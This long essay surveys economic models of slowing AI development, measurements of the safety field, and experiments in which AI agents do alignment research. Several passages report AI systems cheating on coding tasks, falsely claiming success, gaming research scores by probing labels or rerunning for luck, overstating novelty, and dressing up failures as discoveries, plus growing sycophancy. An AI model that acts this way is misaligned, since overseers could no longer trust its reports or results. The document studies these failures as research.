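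The more useful version lets people wait while research lowers the risk. Bostrom assumes a constant annual death rate *m*₀ of 1/40 before launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r*, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

(1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

This is close to the formula in the illustration, but with an annual cost of about 2.4 percentage points instead of 0.5.

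| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These delays are too short in many cases, because the model overstates how many people die during the wait. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. The current 170,000 deaths a day add up to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If Bostrom's formula used that death rate, a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year would justify a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure would be lower, perhaps nine years, because the people alive today would age during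 the delay. At the same rate of safety progress, immediate launch is best only if the starting risk is below about 6%, compared with 19% in the original.

Delay also harms some people far more than others. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and people with hard lives have less to lose from a failed one. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should therefore launch earlier. The argument is weaker for anyone who thinks that people who reach 70 have had a full life and gain little from further years. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that people dislike the prospect of extreme old age mostly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

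### Growth and the value of a life

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from consumption instead of lifespan. In the model of Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone in any given year. If the economy grows at a rate *g* and the annual risk of extinction is *δ*, the planner should stop when

*g* = *δ* × *v*

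where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is what people gain from another year of growth, and the right side is what they expect to lose. As people get richer, *v* rises, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more.

Suppose growth is 10% a year, the risk of extinction is 1% a year and *v* starts at 6. The planner stops when *v* reaches 10. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable (logarithmic utility), that takes 40 years, and the total risk is 33%. The coefficient *γ* measures how quickly the returns to consumption diminish, and it is 1 for logarithmic utility. If *γ* is 3, the planner stops after less than two and a half years, at a total risk of about 2.4%.

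In slides that present the choice as a single gamble, Jones (2025) gives similar limits of 33% with logarithmic utility and 2% or less when *γ* is 2 or 3. The limits differ so much because money can improve life only up to a point when *γ* is 2 or 3. With *γ* at 3 and *v* at 6, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only about 8% better than it is now, and few people would risk their lives for that. But if AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk would rise to 25% even with *γ* at 3. The benefit of a longer life isn't limited in the same way, because someone deciding whether to accept the risk cares about the total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

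The model's greatest weakness for this question is that only stopping can lower the annual risk. It leaves out safety research, so it cannot show whether to slow down or to spend more on safety. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended it to include safety progress during a pause. A year later, Houlden reported that the code had returned local rather than global optima. With the corrected code, some pauses are worthwhile after all.

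Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, spending another dollar per person is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by more than one in ten million, and avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year.

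The best level of spending depends on what the money achieves. Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investment strategist's summary of Jones's results, gives it as 5.9% of GDP if the effort can remove 20% of the risk instead of half. In most of the cases Jones considered, spending at least 1% of GDP was justified without counting future generations. But these results depend entirely on an assumption about how much spending lowers the risk. If the problem needs years of work that money cannot shorten, a budget of that size would soon do little more to reduce the risk.

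### Whether standing still is safe

In Jones's first model, switching AI off removes the danger. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner instead assume that dangerous technologies already exist and that the world cannot safely stay where it is. Existing technology creates a risk every year, and each advance may add a one-off risk that does not depend on how long the advance takes. Suppose the next level of technology takes 20 years to reach, with a 0.1% annual risk until then and a 1% risk from the advance itself. The total risk is about 3%. Going twice as fast lowers it to about 2%, and going half as fast raises it to about 5%, because speed affects only the risk that builds up over time.

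Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk can therefore rise and then fall as societies grow richer, as pollution often does, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may well be high.

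This is a poor argument against slowing AI in particular. The 2024 result is about accelerating all technology equally, whereas an AI slowdown would hold back one technology while others, including protective ones, advanced. Faster growth also reduces risk through safety spending only if people choose to spend more on safety. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's original model, objected that fear of falling behind can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique written with input from Trammell, also advises readers not to let that model change their views much. Aschenbrenner himself acknowledged from the start that eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

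The accounting of risks still applies to AI. A pause stops the risk from training new models but not the risk from models already in use, so it is more attractive while the existing models are fairly harmless.

### Early or late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considers when people should work on reducing risk, but not whether anyone should slow down. He gives one reason to wait, which is that people see a danger more clearly when it is close and can aim their work better. He also gives several reasons to start early. Small changes of course have large effects if made early enough, researchers who improve their methods benefit from them for longer, growth in the field compounds, and some work has to be done in sequence. Ord concluded that effort over the following decade should go more to setting a course, improving methods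 and building the field.

That decade ended in 2024. Ord's reasoning still holds, but someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 would draw different conclusions from it, because little time remains for a field's growth to compound and the danger is near enough to study directly.

Bostrom's more elaborate model assumes that research reduces risk faster once researchers can study the dangerous system directly. Before AGI exists, research lowers the risk by 5% or 10% a year. Once researchers have the system, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for a year, and later to 10% or less. If AGI is available now and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely.

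But those pauses reflect the model's inputs. The same few lengths (3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years) recur across very different starting risks because they are the times at which Bostrom assumed research would slow down. The model gives a sound rule, that a pause should last while research remains fast, but it doesn't estimate how long that will be.

In Bostrom's model, people do better if developers test the system as they go and launch when the results look good than if the launch date is chosen in advance. This holds only if whoever controls the launch will act on a bad result. Testing can make the best average pause longer or shorter. In one scenario, it raises the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk.

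The advice to hurry is the more contentious part. When developers can also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best launch date in the model is often years ahead of schedule. If AGI is five years away, safety progress before then is 10% a year and the starting risk is 20%, the best launch date is 3.7 years early. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A lower death rate would probably weaken the case for hurrying, but this version of the model also assumes that life after AGI is twice as good, which is a separate reason to hurry.

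Bostrom also warns that the models do not by themselves support any policy. For example, a pause that exempted national security work could shift AI development to the military. A premature pause could look pointless and make people less willing to stop when it mattered.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reaches a different conclusion about timing. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top experts at nearly everything. Following a worked example by the AI Futures Project, this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. At any moment, the danger per month is

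[*h* + (*k* × speed)] × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger from models already in use, *k* is here the danger from each step in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge protects against every later model, so learning something early is valuable. The gain from pausing for a month is the knowledge it adds multiplied by all the danger still ahead, minus the danger of living with the current model for another month.

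In this model, a pause helps most at the beginning, because the first AI systems carry little danger and three quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. If safety research keeps its usual share of compute, pausing does more harm than good after about month 16, because the current AI system is by then dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit of waiting. A 12-month pause at the start, with the compute for capability research moved to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

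Gan also tested the argument for pausing late. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to pause is still the beginning. This is also roughly true if half of what researchers learn from early models later becomes useless. The best starting date moves to about month nine only if both happen. Even then, pausing at the best time instead of the start lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%, a far smaller reduction than the one from pausing at all.

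This conflicts less with Bostrom's advice, or with Scott Alexander's plan to stop at the last moment, than it might seem. Gan's period begins when AI can already do the software engineering needed to build its successors, which most people would call late. Someone could accept both results and want companies to continue until they automate AI research, then pause immediately instead of waiting for AGI.

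The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how productive safety research is. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and from a further assumption that those rules are equivalent to a 12-month pause. This gives 8.3% less danger for every month of research. The results follow from the forecasters' judgments and would change with them.

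### Time and effort

A slowdown helps only if risk falls as time passes, and researchers have made very different assumptions about why it would. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that people learn just by waiting. They consider a new technology, such as generative AI, that makes each sector of the economy more productive but might turn out to be harmful. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it is safe. In their model, the best policy is to let the technology spread slowly at first and then faster, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage.

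According to the condition that Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in the *Online Appendix*, derive, a sector should adopt the technology when this year's gain is at least

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the loss from being stuck with it)

where *μ* is the probability that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the rate at which the harm would then appear, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. This leads to their most surprising result, that a technology which improves faster may deserve slower adoption. If the damage grows along with the technology, fast growth makes it much worse to be stuck. With a discount rate of 5%, the present value of the damage is 33 times the first year's amount if it grows by 2% a year, and 100 times if it grows by 4%.

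The result depends on people being able to learn about the harm without using the technology much. The economist Joshua Gans found that when people learn from adoption itself, faster adoption is generally best (cited in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The model also concerns where people use a technology, but the most serious worries about AI begin when a company trains a system, before any sector adopts it.

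In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh also let safety improve with time alone, but they add competition. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capabilities exceed the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the size of the gap. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back out of self-interest, without a government forcing them to. In between, either racing or holding back can be an equilibrium, which fits Grace's simple game about building AI.

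Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, because firms give up less by staying at the threshold. But even if safety could advance almost as fast as capabilities, the firms might still race. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its best models for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh give the firms no way to speed up safety progress, so their model can't be used to compare restraint with safety spending.

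Gan's models allow that comparison. They assume that half of the usual safety progress happens without dedicated compute, for example when a company learns from models it has already released. The other half depends on compute, with diminishing returns. Moving all of a company's chips into safety research, up from the usual 5%, therefore multiplies safety compute by 20 but makes safety progress only 2.7 times as fast. These assumptions favour pausing over extra spending. If researchers could turn more chips into proportionally more safety, extra spending would do much better and a pause relatively worse.

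They also limit what a regulator can promise. Suppose a government wants to keep the danger below roughly 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and to delay AI by no more than a year so that it keeps its lead. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. With every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them take about 17 months. Researchers have 30 months with the year's delay, so the government can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed.

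Gan offers a plan that comes close to this limit. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows the normal path of development a year late. Compute quadruples in that year, so the company can develop AI at the original speed with an eighth of its chips instead of half and use the rest for safety research. If safety research is 69% as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%.

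Customers would get nothing for 30 months, a loss equal to 13% of the value of five years of services. Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate whatever the company does. A company with no customers for 30 months would struggle to buy the chips this growth requires, unless a government paid for them.

The paper on allocation considers whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Only the latter would slow AI down. If customers gave up 11.5% of their services over the 18 months, with the safety work concentrated early, the risk would fall from 75% to 51%. Also allowing cuts to capability research would lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

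The parallel approach's apparent advantage depends on the assumption that once the 18 months are over, customers can immediately use all the compute that went into research, which makes any delay expensive for them. If less than about 64% of the company's compute would then serve customers, slowing capability research is cheaper. Gan notes that one leading company's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of compute spending going to things other than serving paying customers. If that share is typical, slowing down is the cheaper way to get more safety. A 51% risk would still be intolerable, regardless of who paid to reduce it.

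### Discounting and future people

Someone who discounts the future gives less weight to benefits and harms the later they come. Climate economists have long argued about the right discount rate. A higher rate can strengthen or weaken the case for slowing AI, depending on whether the benefits of AI arrive before or after the harm.

In Bostrom's basic model, the benefit of launching AI is centuries of extra life and the harm comes at launch, so discounting shrinks the benefit and favours waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately without discounting, but to wait 29 years if the discount rate is 3%. The discount rate hardly matters if research lowers the risk quickly. When the risk halves each year, the best delay is 3.9 years at either discount rate. If life after AI would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead favour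 an earlier launch.

Jones's gamble works in a similar way. Suppose AI would permanently raise annual growth from 2% to 10%, utility is logarithmic and a year of life is worth six years of consumption. A planner with a 1% discount rate would accept a 50% risk of extinction in return, while one with a 5% rate would accept 20%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms that care more about the future find restraint easier, because racing brings profits now and disaster later.

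How much weight future people get matters even more. If only existing people count, every death during a delay counts against delaying. If people who do not yet exist count equally, those deaths are still terrible, but they hardly affect the total, because others will be born. Extinction would prevent all those later lives. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower the total risk when the danger from AI is high compared with the other dangers that AI could remove, such as those from synthetic biology.

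*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) puts this comparison in mathematical form. People should wait until the proportional yearly increase in their chance of surviving the launch is no greater than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If the other risks total 0.5% a year, the best delay is about 14 years, by which time AI risk has fallen to 4.5%. If they total 0.1%, the best delay is about 29 years. Bostrom's formula gives a delay of eight months for the same AI risk and rate of safety progress, or around a decade with a realistic death rate.

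Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and warned that people who cared only about their own survival would have reason to accept more risk. This is a problem for the parallel approach, because once safety research lowers the risk to a level the people in charge of AI accept for themselves, they may launch while everyone who cares about later generations would still want to wait.

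## Measurements of safety research and its dependence on capable models

Most of the formal models had to assume how fast safety research lowers the risk. Existing measurements cover factors that affect that rate, such as the number of researchers and the share of their work that AI systems can take over.

### The size of the field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (September 2025) estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so technical staff grew by about 26% a year and non-technical staff by about 71%.

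These numbers are rough because the author guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety, and later admitted that some guesses may have been too high. One commenter thought the total was probably much too low. Another saw signs that growth was levelling off, but the author replied that the data stopped in September and missed any organisation founded later in the year. The field has probably grown a lot since. Organisers of AI safety research fellowships expected 2,000–2,500 people to complete them in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed a year earlier, though not all fellows will stay in the field.

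Far more people work on AI capabilities than on safety, by more than ten to one according to informal estimates. A precise ratio is hard to give because an engineer who makes models more reliable may be helping with both.

Compute may matter more than people, and outsiders know less about it. Gan assumed in his models that 5% of a company's compute went to safety. A company's accounts can show how much it spends on research but not how much of that research concerns safety. Safety papers and grants are also hard to count, because somebody has to decide which ones are about safety, and titles are a poor guide.

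### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace that kind of judgment with a measurement. They examined whether a model's score on a safety benchmark (a standard test) measures anything beyond its general ability. If bigger models automatically get better safety scores, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

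They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They used the first principal component of these scores, the weighted combination on which the models differ most, as a general capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means opposite rankings.

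| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 | 0.77 |
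| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average, so the benchmarks in the top five rows resemble ordinary capability tests. The list of safety benchmarks includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers used them to study scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

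A higher score always means safer behaviour, so a negative number means that more capable models did worse on safety. More capable models scored higher on tests of moral knowledge, but they were also more likely to flatter the user. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, though they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each benchmark. If the distinction holds, capability progress solves some safety problems but worsens others that safety researchers will have to solve separately.

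A correlation across models from different companies doesn't show what causes it. Companies with the best models may also spend the most on safety training, in which case some of the apparent effect of capability is due to that training. A benchmark that is useless for comparing models can also still be good for comparing methods. The Brier score, which rewards a model for being confident only when it is right, correlates with accuracy at 0.955 across language models, but someone who tries two techniques on the same model can still use it to find out which one gives confidence levels that better match the model's accuracy.

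The sample included models such as Llama-3 70B, which are far weaker than those of 2026, so the exact figures may have changed. Newer models still misbehave under pressure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These two results don't establish a trend, but they show that greater capability alone had not made models honest by early 2026.

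### Capability spillovers

A capability spillover is an advance in capabilities that results from safety research. Training on human feedback is the best-known example. People pick the better answer from each pair that a model produces. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the original model until the reward model rates its answers highly.

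Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 as a way to teach goals that nobody can write down as a formula. It also helped turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT used the same approach later that year, and its success brought the industry many customers and investors. So the spillover was partly technical and partly financial. The financial part is easy to miss because the method doesn't make models larger, but it can make them pleasant enough to use that they attract money for building larger ones.

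Critics have good reason to regret this. Companies wanted obedient, helpful models for commercial reasons, and people prefer clever assistants, so training on preferences is partly training for competence. Preference training also gives only limited protection. Where human judgment is systematically wrong, it removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. In the sample of Ren and colleagues, calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in untuned ones, although chat training involves more than human feedback.

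Defenders can answer that an assistant that ignores its instructions isn't safe either, and that researchers had to get the simple method working before they could study where it fails. They can also argue that companies would soon have found something similar, because the need was obvious and training on well-written examples achieves part of the same effect. This is a good argument that the harm was small, but if so, safety researchers also gained little safety by inventing the method first. The size of both the harm and the benefit depends on how many months they saved, which nobody can now find out.

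In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made most of its new research "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares later encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that such secrecy lowers the quality of alignment research, because researchers stop talking freely to one another and avoid promising topics, and that it keeps results from the people who build the most advanced systems. The essay describes the benefit as a small slowdown in AI, whose size it leaves readers to estimate. It also quotes an admission from inside the institute that its staff had been too cautious and should have shared more.

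A rough calculation supports the essay's claim as a general rule. Suppose ten people work on capabilities for every one on safety, all equally productive. Even if each safety researcher's published work helped capabilities as much as a full-time capabilities researcher would, publishing would speed up capabilities by only 10%, leaving safety researchers 91% of the time they would otherwise have had. Secrecy would therefore be worthwhile only if it slowed safety research by less than about 9%, and slowing it by half would do much more harm than good.

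The calculation applies to average results, but training on human feedback was far from average. If a discovery would speed up capabilities by 30%, keeping it secret makes sense as long as secrecy slows safety research by less than about 23%. One reply to the essay describes a sensible version of this policy. When an idea matters only if it is true, and anyone who builds advanced AI would have to discover it along the way, a researcher can wait for someone else to publish it before discussing the safety work that depends on it. The reply's author decides case by case and finds this stressful, never knowing whether the decisions were right.

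Work on problems that appear only in very capable systems should spill over less, because no company can yet make money from the solutions. However, such problems are hard to study in advance.

### AI systems as safety researchers

The parallel approach would look much stronger if AI systems could do the safety research themselves, because a company can add AI researchers as fast as it can add chips. Two experiments in 2026, involving researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, tested whether AI systems can do this research.

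Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to outperform its teacher. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

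Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings in a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The 0.97 figure is probably too high. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. They also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out the correct label for an example by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see if it worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.

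The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the necessary signal from the larger model, and that a better set-up might succeed. They also observe that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit peculiarities of the data and models they work with.

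In the later, broader experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about 30 minutes on one chip and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. That check only caught losses, so it doesn't rule out that some methods also made the models more capable.

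The best methods closed 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82% for deception and 67% for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They closed only 26% for sycophancy, the behaviour that was worse in more capable models in Ren and colleagues' data. On all ten problems, the leading methods also beat the original models on a test the agents had never seen.

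Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people had submitted ideas for, after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But each person had at most eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea passed the ability check with a score above zero, which left the agents a very low bar to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

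Their monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods they report came from a cheating attempt, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Human researchers with AI assistance are getting faster too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study that randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, matched the others' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Safety and capabilities researchers both do this kind of engineering, so the result is little help in judging which group gains more.

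### Research without a score

Epoch AI's tests were less encouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

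*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. A safety researcher who made the same mistake might treat missing answers as evidence that a model never deceives anyone.

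Epoch's results seem to contradict Anthropic's. Part of the explanation is that agents do well when they have a score to improve and badly when they have to judge what matters, but agents also struggled in another Epoch study that did provide a score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The better result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after adjusting for slower training, and it seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better number, and overstated how new their work was.

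Owen and Bye compared the models with a finished, successful human paper, while Chen and colleagues compared them with human first drafts. The agents in the Anthropic experiment also started with small models that had received little safety training for these problems, so known techniques could improve them a lot. Both sets of results are consistent with AI systems being excellent at searching through variations on published methods but still poor at inventing new ones or interpreting unexpected results. However, Epoch's work isn't safety research, and its tests can't show how much of the alignment problem depends on those weaker skills.

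How much AI can speed up safety research depends heavily on how much of the work it can automate. If a fifth of the work can't be automated and AI does the rest 50 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 4.6 times as fast, and speeding up the automated part further could never bring that above five. People who think nearly all of alignment consists of measurable problems can therefore expect safety research to accelerate enormously without a slowdown in AI development, while those who think the hard part is deciding what to measure should expect much less acceleration.

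### From today's models to stronger ones

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, think the hard part is large and that AI systems may do it badly without anyone noticing. They set aside the danger that those systems might deliberately sabotage the work. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps to judge whether the next is safe. Developers can't check that judgment by releasing a dangerous system, so they must infer safety from indirect tests. Other sciences correct such inferences through repeated trial and error, but here an error could be catastrophic.

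A large volume of evidence could mislead if it all depends on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose someone gives even odds that a new model is safe, then reads ten papers that each double the odds in its favour. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. AI systems doing research are especially likely to share assumptions if they had the same training, and they can produce papers far faster than people can read them.

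The argument doesn't show that such errors are common, and human researchers make them too. But it does point to a limit of the Anthropic results, which apply only to failures that somebody already knows how to measure. Another version of the paper by Chen and colleagues has a more modest title that reflects this limit, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

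Chen and colleagues partly tested whether the agents' methods carry over by applying them to larger models. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the largest had only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the researchers retrained each model. They didn't test whether a fix survives extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models go through.

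In the experiment closest to the real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, of only 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the final score. The two models were also close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch's index. The result supports aligning AI in small steps, but provides little evidence about a large jump in capability.

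Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures will appear only when agents work for days on end, which would make each experiment much longer. If a test took two days instead of 30 minutes, a team of five agents running one test each would need 60 days to try 150 methods. More chips would let them run more tests at once, but the agents improved their methods by learning from earlier results, so they would still have to wait for those results. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

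## Simulations of how much time a slowdown would gain

If alignment researchers have to wait for experiments, their progress depends partly on how many months they have. Restrictions that sound alike can add very different amounts of time. The AI Futures Project used its computer model of AI progress to estimate how long several restrictions would delay dangerous systems. The median estimates range from two or three days to about a year.

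### How a restriction becomes a delay

The model measures capability by effective compute, which is the computing power spent on training multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Companies can raise effective compute by using more chips or by improving their algorithms and data. Those improvements depend on the compute available for experiments and on the labour of human and AI researchers. Better AI systems do better research, so progress in the model can speed up further progress.

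A restriction reduces one or more of these inputs. A cap on research compute leaves fewer chips for experiments, training and AI researchers. A waiting period, which is a required delay between finishing a model and using it to improve later models, leaves the chips alone but makes companies do their research with older AI. The forecasters run the model with and without the restriction and compare when it reaches certain milestones:

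- Automated Coder: a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: AI matches the best people at AI research and so automates it fully.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI beats the best experts at virtually all intellectual tasks and can automate nearly all white-collar work.

Cutting compute delays these milestones by less than the size of the cut suggests. In a modified version of the model, a company that loses 90% of its research compute at first progresses at a tenth of its former speed. But its software keeps improving, so it gets more out of its remaining chips and partly recovers its pace. The median result is a sixfold slowdown, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

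That interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how fast software is improving now. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms make training compute about 3.5 times as effective each year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 37. Another important number in the AI Futures Project's model, how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

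### Comparing the restrictions

On 1 December, Lifland published estimates for delayed training and waiting periods. Anthropic had already committed to a limited form of each. The estimate for a cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Restriction | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run, with other research continuing | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
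| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to automated AI research and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months to automated AI research and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to the rapid progress that follows automated AI research |

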